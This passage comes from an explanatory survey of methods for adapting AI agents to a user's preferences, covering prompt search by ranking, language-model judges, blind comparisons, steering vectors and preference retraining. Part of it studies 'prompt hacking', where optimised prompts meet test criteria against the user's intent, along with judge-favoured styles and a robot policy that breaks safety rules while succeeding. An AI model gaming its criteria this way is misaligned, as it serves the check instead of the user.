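Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which APOHF searched for a prompt that would make an image generator produce a particular picture. They put ten close paraphrases of the ideal prompt in each pool of 200. The experiment therefore tests how well APOHF searches a pool that is known to contain good prompts, which a real user's pool may not.

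One remedy is to keep adding drafts based on the current favourites. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, using a language model in place of the user. They started with 20 prompts, and after rounds 10 and 20 the program dropped the ten weakest and had the writer produce ten variations on the leaders. Compared with keeping the original 20, this significantly improved accuracy on 8 of the 16 tasks and did not significantly reduce it on the others. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.9% on a task about who is lying, and from 61.1% to 67.2% on one about recognising geometric shapes.

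Growing the pool makes the search more like the local search over vectors, where each round starts from the last winner. The prompt search can also get stuck in the same way, because variations on a crowded itinerary are likely to be crowded too.

### A language model in the user's place

The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) runs for 30 rounds. Each round compares one pair of prompts on 25 different questions, for a total of 750 comparisons, though one of the published figures gives 50 per round. At the pace of the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study, a person would take about nine hours to make 750 comparisons. With a language model as judge, ten rounds took about three to four and a half minutes on a question-answering test.

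PDO counts how often each prompt has beaten each other prompt, instead of using a network to predict appeal, and chooses pairs by double Thompson sampling. For a pair with w wins and l losses, it represents the unknown win rate by the probability distribution Beta(w + 1, l + 1), which is wide after a few comparisons and narrow after many. In each round, it draws a random win rate for each pair from these distributions and picks a prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw. It then draws again to pick an opponent, leaving out prompts that the first one already clearly beats. Little-tested prompts sometimes draw high win rates, so PDO keeps testing them. At the end, it returns the prompt that won more than half its comparisons against the largest number of rivals.

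Among methods that don't use the correct answers, PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. Many of its leads were small, but on the lying task it reached 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) needs far fewer comparisons because its judge also explains its choices. The method starts with a pool of two prompts. In each round, the judge compares outputs from two prompts without seeing the prompts, picks the better outputs, and writes feedback. An optimiser model then uses the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The process takes 15 rounds.

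Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on 148 instructions that GPT-4o had failed to follow at least once in 20 attempts, such as writing a minimum number of sentences. After optimisation, GPT-4o followed 82.4% of them in all 20 attempts. TextGrad, a method that repeatedly criticises and rewrites a single prompt, reached 84.5%, which is not a meaningful difference. PrefPO achieved 90% of its final result within five rounds. Part of this success comes from a final step in which the program ran each prompt 20 times and chose the one with the best pass rate. This step would be unavailable for a matter of taste.

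Their experiments suggest that writing the prompts matters more than judging the outputs, though the comparison is rough. Compared with using GPT-4o for both, using the stronger GPT-5 to write the prompts improved the result by 11.5%, and using it to judge the outputs improved the result by 6.1%.

### When the judge's favourite isn't the user's

A judge can fail because the task is too hard for it. When two prompts led to different answers on the geometric shapes task, the Llama model that served as PDO's judge picked the correct answer only 59% of the time. PDO's final prompt scored 59.8%, although the same pool contained a prompt that scored 71.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 87% of the time on the same task, so stronger models reduce this problem.

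More capable judges may still reward something other than what the user wants. Wu and colleagues warn that PDO may produce styles the judge favours. Because the same Llama model had guided the search and scored the results on the question-answering test, they had four other models rescore ten of PDO's prompts and ten from a rival method. PDO led by 0.18 points on a five-point scale with the Llama model and by 0.09 to 0.20 with the others, so the Llama model's own preferences don't explain the lead. In a small check with ten people and 20 pairs of answers, people agreed with the Llama model's scores 87% of the time on average. But they were judging accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, on which most people have similar preferences.

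Singhal and colleagues looked for prompt hacking, their term for prompts that meet the test's criteria in ways the user wouldn't want. One of TextGrad's prompts changed a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. Others banned words that the original instruction allowed. A language model flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for hacking and 86% of TextGrad's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original instructions, so the absolute figures are probably too high. Telling the optimiser to make as few changes as possible lowered PrefPO's rate to 31%, but also lowered its success rate from 82.4% to 75.7%. A user can catch this kind of hacking by reading the final prompt, which is an advantage of text over a list of numbers.

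Judges are least reliable when they stand in for one particular person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took users' complaints from real conversations and had language models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. They then selected the cases where only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem. A strong judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for answers from a large model and 54% for those from a small one. Some of these cases may be misclassified, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations. In cleaner tests with planted errors, the judge chose correctly 54.6% and 80.9% of the time.

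Their real-conversation test also excludes the feedback that matters most for personal adaptation. They kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question and discarded about half of it, including requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan. A judge who doesn't know the user has even less information to judge by in those cases.

Describing the user to the judge is of limited help. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four chat models without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment while playing each participant from a profile. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but their individual choices matched the real participants' far less often than participants matched their own earlier choices when they judged again. The simulated users were also more influenced than the participants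 by an answer's position on the screen.

A language model is therefore useful for removing drafts that make the agent fail at its task, so the user only has to compare the rest on taste. However, the model may also remove an unusual draft that the user would have loved.

### Trials with real people

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a few human comparisons are enough to pick a winner from a pool. The study recruited 960 people online for sessions of about seven and a half minutes. In one version, participants compared pairs drawn from a pool of 20 answers to a question about food. The method modeled an answer's appeal as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding and treated people's choices as free of mistakes, so each choice ruled out every set of weights that contradicted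 it.

When people followed their own tastes, they preferred the selected answer to the model's default 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. A random answer from the pool beat the default only 43.8% of the time. Finding the best of 20 unrelated answers would take 19 comparisons, so the program evidently benefited from similarities among the answers in the pool. However, beating the default doesn't prove that it found the best answer.

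Most of the improvement came from fitting weights to the choices. A simpler version that showed random pairs reached 76.7% after ten comparisons. With images, where participants made 20 comparisons in a pool of 40, the two versions reached 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

Pădurean and colleagues' method selects one answer to one question, but a prompt also has to work on future tasks. Someone who likes a suggestion of fish for dinner may only want fish that evening, and an agent that treats this as a standing instruction will keep suggesting it. Comparisons for a prompt should therefore cover several tasks, which makes each comparison less informative about any one task.

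Kirk and colleagues tested prompts that a model wrote without any search. For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised their survey answers, past conversations and ratings in a short profile, which became part of the prompt. The others got a prompt with only basic facts such as age and employment. The two groups' results hardly differed, and participants preferred two models with retrained weights to either kind of prompt. Retraining on each person's own ratings was only slightly better than retraining on everyone's together. Writing a prompt from a profile is evidently a weak form of adaptation, though the experiment didn't measure how much participants could have improved the prompts by comparing several drafts.

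These trials all involve conversation or pictures. For agents that use tools, the nearest studies from 2026 each lack part of the procedure. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) includes a test of learning when a user wants the agent to search the web, but a program supplied the feedback. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people steered a team of agents, but they did so with written comments and direct edits to the plan. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), 41 people made pairwise choices between text answers, but the aim was to find a suitable model for each person, and participants wrote their own prompts. There still seems to be no direct evidence that a person can adapt a tool-using agent's prompt with a few rankings. Doing so would probably take more effort than the food trial, because one run of such an agent can involve dozens of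 steps and the next run may differ.

### Asking for a sentence instead of a ranking

A ranking only orders the options the user has seen. If a user ranks six travel plans that all pack in too much, the ranking shows only which is least bad. The user can instead type "Leave the afternoons free" in a few seconds, and the prompt writer can turn that comment into a prompt outside the original pool.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, argue that such comments work somewhat like gradients because they indicate which way to change the prompt. In their method, an evaluator compares each new draft with the current best one and explains its choice, and the writer sees all the explanations so far. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the number of rounds this method needs doesn't depend on how many ways the prompt could change. They also say that methods without such directions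 slow down exponentially as the number of possible ways increases. That is too pessimistic for the ranking methods described earlier, which slow down only in proportion to it on smooth, bowl-shaped objectives.

Experiments with prompts suggest that learning from written comments works better than using scores alone. Averaged over four tasks, Feedback Descent, which learns from written comments, scored 62.4 with one language model and 66.6 with another. GEPA, which also learns from written comments, scored 61.3 and 67.0. MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and examples by their scores alone, scored 55.1 and 59.7. However, the methods differ in other ways too, and the feedback described exactly which requirements an answer had met or broken, which is more detail than most users will write.

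Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide evidence from real users' comments. Giving a model the user's complaint raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The large model could fix most problems without the complaint, so the complaint mattered most where the model couldn't infer what was wrong, which is often the case with personal preferences.

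According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), an earlier analysis of ChatGPT conversations found that most of the usable feedback consisted of short retries and follow-ups, with little detailed criticism. People can also give the wrong reason for a correct preference. Someone who dislikes a travel plan because it starts too early may blame the hotel, and the writer will then change the hotel. Rankings are still needed for preferences that are hard to put into words.

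A query can combine the two kinds of answer with little extra effort. The user picks the best of about six runs and may add a sentence on what is still wrong with it. The writer drafts two or three new prompts from that sentence, and the next query includes them alongside the previous winner and a few drafts that ignore the comment. One of the new drafts will probably win if the user's explanation was right. Otherwise, the user can still choose the previous winner, and the mistake has used up one query. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach with agents that carry out long tasks. The user can comment before and after the agent acts, and the agent stores the comments in a memory, so a preference explained once can carry over to later tasks.

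## Judging the result and deciding when to change the weights

A search always produces a winner, even when all the candidates are equally good. With 15 such prompts, the best of 15 runs will look about 1.7 standard deviations better than average just because the agent's runs vary. If the prompts differ as much as repeated runs of one prompt do, about half of the winner's lead is luck, which will disappear the next time the agent runs. Testing whether the winner beats the original prompt therefore requires new runs rather than the rankings used to pick it.

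### Fresh comparisons with the original prompt

The program runs the agent under both prompts from the same starting situation, so that neither gets an easier one. It shows the two runs in random order without labels, and the user picks the better one. The starting situations should be new, because the winning prompt may suit only the ones used in the search.

If the prompts are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss. One prompt or the other wins 14 or more of 20 comparisons about 12% of the time, and 15 or more about 4% of the time. The new prompt therefore needs at least 15 wins out of 20 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The table gives the new prompt's chance of reaching the required number of wins.

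| How often the user really prefers the new prompt | 20 comparisons (15 wins needed) | 50 comparisons (33 needed) | 100 comparisons (61 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 42% | 78% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

If the adapted agent falls short in 20 comparisons, that is weak evidence that the adaptation failed. If it passes, the size of the improvement is still uncertain, since 15 wins out of 20 are consistent with any true preference rate from 51% to 91%.

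Checking the result can take as much work as adapting the agent. Twenty comparisons require 40 rollouts, the same number as a search with 20 pairwise choices. With ten-second clips, 100 comparisons take 33 minutes to watch, while a search with 20 rankings of 15 clips each takes 50 minutes.

In a check of 20 comparisons, the user can stop at the sixth loss, because 15 wins are no longer possible. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, this happens after about 12 comparisons on average. The user can also get more information from the same 40 runs by ranking them in four groups of ten, each with five runs from each prompt. If the quality of the runs follows a bell curve, this raises the 42% in the table to nearly 60%, because each run is compared with five runs from the other prompt instead of one.

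Testing several finalists makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten finalists are no better than the original, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them wins at least 15 of 20 comparisons.

### Changes that nobody ranked

A user who ranks robots by gait may not notice that the preferred one strains its joints. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in language models that rewrote texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and made 2,048 requests, each for changes to three of these features. They then calculated how much of the total change went in a direction other than the requested one, on a scale where 0 means no side effects.

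The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. A model asked to raise only reading difficulty by 0.3 would score about the same if it also raised formality by 0.3. Part of the 0.718 comes from changing the requested features in the wrong proportions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

When asked only to make texts harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make them more formal as a side effect. Its outputs ended farther from the target when the request opposed this tendency, as in "harder to read but less formal", than when the request matched it (0.535 against 0.404).

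Better prompts didn't solve the problem, even when they told the model to change nothing else. On a simpler task with two features, retraining a smaller model reduced the average distance between its outputs and the target from 0.300 to 0.119, but the sideways share of the change rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The 0.147 understates the original model's side effects because that model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects.

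A high success rate can also hide side effects. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a robot policy completed its task in 99.5% of 200 episodes but met the safety rules in only 85.0%, so it must have broken those rules in at least 29 successful episodes.

A program can check for side effects without taking up the user's time. It runs the agent under the old and new prompts, including on tasks not used in the search, and logs quantities such as a robot's falls, joint forces and energy use, or a travel-booking agent's spending and number of questions. Rare accidents take many runs to detect. If the robot doesn't fall in 20 runs, its true fall rate could be as high as 14%, but 300 runs without a fall lower that limit to 1%. If the program logs 20 quantities, about one will appear to change at the 5% level by chance, so any surprising change needs a second set of runs.

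### Finding out which limit stopped the search

If the new prompt isn't good enough, three tests can help show whether more rankings would have helped. All three need a rough automatic measure of the wanted behaviour, such as whether the speed is within 0.2 of the target.

The quickest test is to check whether any prompt succeeds. The program tries 300 very different prompts, drawn from other recordings, other wordings and large random changes. A success shows that the agent can produce the behaviour and gives the search a better starting point. One success could be a fluke, so the program should run that prompt about 20 more times. If all 300 runs fail, prompts of this kind probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but a rare prompt that works could still exist.

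*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a frozen policy had to walk a simulated ant through a maze. In both mazes tested, the policy failed all 75 attempts on its own, and it also failed all 75 with each of seven steering methods.

The second test prompts the agent with an excerpt from a demonstration of the wanted behaviour or, if the agent takes text, with a step-by-step description of the demonstration. If this works, the agent already had the skill, and the search started too far from a prompt that works. The prompt should also work from starting situations other than the demonstration's own, because otherwise the agent may only be continuing a movement that was already under way. If the test fails, it becomes more likely that the agent lacks the skill, but the excerpt may have been uninformative or its returns-to-go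 may have been wrong, so it is better to try several excerpts.

The third test repeats the original search with an automatic stand-in for the user, which can answer far more queries. In the ideal bowl from the earlier calculation, 200 error-free rankings of 15 reduce the distance to the best prompt by a factor of more than 10,000. If the stand-in finds a good prompt, the user's search had too few queries. If the repeated search still ends far from the target, more rankings of the same kind are unlikely to help.

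Chang and colleagues ran a similar test in which they generated many rewrites and had a program keep the one closest to the target. The best of four rewrites from Llama-3.1-8B was closer than a single rewrite from the much stronger GPT-4.1 (an error of 0.404 versus 0.429). Each further doubling, up to 128 rewrites, reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but only rarely, so finding one depends on how many rewrites can be generated.

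Like a language-model judge, the stand-in may reward something the user doesn't want. When Chang and colleagues retrained a model solely to avoid side effects, the side effects almost vanished, but the model became worse at making the requested change. So a prompt that wins with the stand-in must still pass the user's blind comparison.

A search can also fail because of the search method. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small agent that could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. It took the upper route 43% of the time. Three existing methods of steering its internal activity left this figure between 41% and 49%, while their own method, described below, raised it to 82%. Someone who had tried only the first three would have wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't be steered toward the upper route.

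If a demonstration works but a long automatic search from the original prompt doesn't, the search probably got stuck at a local optimum or in a flat region. The remedy is to start from a different prompt. If all three tests fail, the agent probably lacks the skill, and methods other than prompting are worth considering.

### Retraining on preferred and rejected runs

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) retrains policies that perform well but take too many risks. It learns from 100 preferred runs, which are safe and successful, and 20 rejected runs, which are unsafe. Its loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose method Zhao and colleagues also adapted for tuning goals.

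That loss compares a better and a worse action in the same situation, but two recorded robot runs rarely pass through exactly the same states. PREFINE therefore draws an alternative action from the current policy at each recorded state. It treats the recorded action as better than the alternative in a preferred run, and as worse in a rejected run. Some of these labels are wrong, because the alternative may be just as safe as the recorded action.

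For each step of a preferred run, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) − λ · log π(recorded action | state).

Δ measures how much more the new policy favours the recorded action over the alternative than the old policy did. The second term makes the policy imitate the recorded action. With β = 0.05 and λ = 1.6, the settings for seven of the 12 tasks, the imitation term initially pushes the policy towards the recorded action about 64 times as strongly as the comparison term does. PREFINE is therefore closer to imitation than its name suggests. Without the imitation term, the policy's return collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

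The preference data and the pretrained start still seem to matter, because a policy that only imitated the same safe runs was unsafe on six of the 12 tasks. PREFINE was unsafe on one. These are some of its results, where a cost below 1 counts as safe:

| Task | Reward, before and after | Cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.93 → 0.93 | 8.04 → 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.99 → 0.86 | 8.01 → 0.15 |
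| Hopper, speed limit | 0.93 → 0.66 | 8.24 → 0.33 |
| Ball, running | 0.95 → 0.41 | 3.88 → 0.41 |
| Car, circling | 0.97 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 1.23 |

The average reward over all 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Some of this loss is unavoidable where breaking the speed limit earns a higher reward, but the drop doesn't fit the claim that PREFINE retains expert-level performance.

Retraining took about an hour and a half per task. A program sorted the runs by their recorded cost, so the study doesn't show how well PREFINE works when a person sorts them and makes mistakes. The preferred runs came from existing recordings, which can include behaviour that the agent never produces. This gives retraining an important advantage over ranking the agent's own attempts.

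Other retraining methods may need more or less data. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), reward models trained on between 100 and 500,000 comparisons were good enough to make a game agent consistently reach a particular jump pad, though more comparisons generally gave better results.

### Adding a vector that can be removed

Poupart and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Their method builds one vector and adds it to the activations at every step:

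1. Run the policy a few times, or take some demonstrations, and give each run a score.
2. For each action in these runs, calculate which change to the activations would have made that action more likely.
3. Multiply each of these changes by how much better than average the run turned out, and average the results to get the vector v.
4. Add αv to the activations from then on. The strength α comes from a limit on how much the action probabilities may change.

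Setting α to 0 restores the original agent exactly.

The two-route agent shows why this can work where older methods fail. Those methods compare the activations in good runs with those in bad runs. At the junction, the agent sees the same thing whichever route it is about to take, so the difference between the activations is zero. The activations differ only after the agent has chosen a route.

The new method uses the actions themselves. Let d be the change in activations that favours going up over going down, and suppose the agent goes up 43% of the time. A run that went up and scored +1 contributes 0.57d, and one that went down and scored −1 contributes 0.43d. Both contributions favour going up, and they sum to d. One demonstration of each route raised the upper route's share to 82%, the same as 20 of the agent's own runs did.

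The researchers also tested the method on a chess policy that imitates human players, fitting one vector for each of three tactics with 40 puzzles per tactic. On new puzzles, each vector made the right move about 1.5 times as likely on average, and adding all three made it about 2.2 times as likely. The three vectors contain 1,152 numbers, while ordinary fine-tuning changed 663,552 weights for a similar result. Five puzzles per tactic gave most of the benefit.

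The results in simulated football were much less consistent. One team's completed passes rose from 6 to 30 per match, while its average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4, a change well within the variation between matches. But when the researchers fitted vectors to increase passing in other teams, passes in one of them fell from 70 to 28. Each figure comes from only five matches. The effect depends on which runs are used for fitting, so the user has to check its direction as well as its size.

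A program did all the scoring in these experiments. A person could presumably mark runs as good or bad instead, but nobody has measured how many runs they would have to mark.

Older kinds of added vector have proved fragile in language models. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method on separate data and then kept it fixed, as a user would in practice. On a hallucination test, one method raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a different role. Some methods also reduced accuracy on unrelated reading and knowledge tests. The benchmark doesn't include Policy Gradient Steering, but anyone using that method should run the same checks.

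### Correcting a policy that must stay fixed

Sometimes nobody may alter the policy at all, for example because a regulator has approved it in its current form. Hossain and colleagues combine such a policy with a second, smaller one trained for the new goal. Each policy recommends an action and indicates how certain it is. For one joint, let the fixed policy recommend a force μ₁ with standard deviation σ₁, and the second policy a force μ₂ with standard deviation σ₂. The combined force is

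(α · μ₁/σ₁² + (1 − α) · μ₂/σ₂²) / (α/σ₁² + (1 − α)/σ₂²),

where α is the share of trust given to the fixed policy. Suppose the fixed policy recommends 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second recommends 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and α is 0.5. The robot then applies 0.26. If both were equally certain, it would apply 0.5.

This method needs only the fixed policy's recommendations and their spread at every step. However, training the second policy took the full set of recorded data. The goal also has to be given as weights on speed, energy use and staying upright, so a user who can only rank runs would first have to estimate those weights, as in Promptable Behaviors.

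The combination improved performance in four of 12 tests, made little difference in five and reduced it in three. These counts overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best setting for each test after seeing the scores. With α set to 0.5 in every test, the combination beat the fixed policy in only two, and its average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the fixed policy.

It did worst with policies that were already skilled. In nine further tests with such policies, it helped in two and hurt in seven, even with the best α for each (according to the paper's summary, it hurt in all nine). One walking robot's return fell from 4,920 to 78 even though the fixed policy had 90% of the trust, so small corrections can evidently upset a good gait easily.

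The method's main strength is that it tolerates a useless second policy. When the researchers replaced the second policy with a random one, the combination still scored 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the fixed policy alone and 164 for a simple average of the two. But it scored only 640 when they used a trained second policy damaged with noise. A damaged policy may still be confident in bad actions, and the formula then gives those actions too much weight.

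### Staying with the prompt or moving on

| Option | Data used in the studies | Access needed | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | About 20 rankings of 15 runs | Inputs and outputs | Restore the old prompt | Side effects, and no new skills |
| Added vector | 2 to 20 runs for the two-route agent, 40 puzzles per chess tactic | Activations and gradients | Stop adding the vector | The opposite effect in some agents |
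| Second policy | A full set of recordings and a goal expressed as weights | The fixed policy's recommendations at every step | Switch off the second policy | Severe losses in skilled agents |
| Retraining with PREFINE | 100 preferred and 20 rejected runs | All the weights | Reload a saved copy | Worse performance on the original task |

Staying with the prompt makes sense if any of the three tests found a prompt that works, because the remaining problem is finding a better one. It also makes sense if many people share the agent and want different things, since each person can have a separate prompt. An imperfect prompt may still be the better choice if retraining would lower the agent's performance by a quarter, as it did on average with PREFINE.

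Retraining is most justified when hundreds of varied prompts and several demonstrations have all failed. The case is also strong when everyone who uses the agent wants the same change, because one round of retraining then serves them all. Retraining need not be permanent. A saved copy of the weights restores the old agent, and a LoRA correction, which *SafeVLA-Bench* used for its preference training, can be stored separately and switched off. The greater danger is that nobody notices damage to other skills until the agent needs them.

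If the agent sometimes shows the wanted behaviour but no prompt makes it reliable, an added vector is worth trying before retraining, since it needs little data and is easy to remove. If the agent never shows the behaviour, the program needs outside examples, which can also be used to fit a vector. In one football test, Poupart and colleagues fitted a vector to another team's matches, and completed passes rose from 9 to 48 per match, but the steered team could already pass. The cheetah whose user wants speed 6 will probably need retraining on recordings of fast runs, or practice in a simulator.

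The runs ranked during an unsuccessful prompt search can still be useful. Twenty rankings of 15 runs each produce 300 ranked runs, two and a half times as many as PREFINE used. The program should save every run with the prompt that produced it. The top and bottom runs of each ranking could then serve as preferred and rejected examples, provided the top runs are actually good and not just the best of a bad group.
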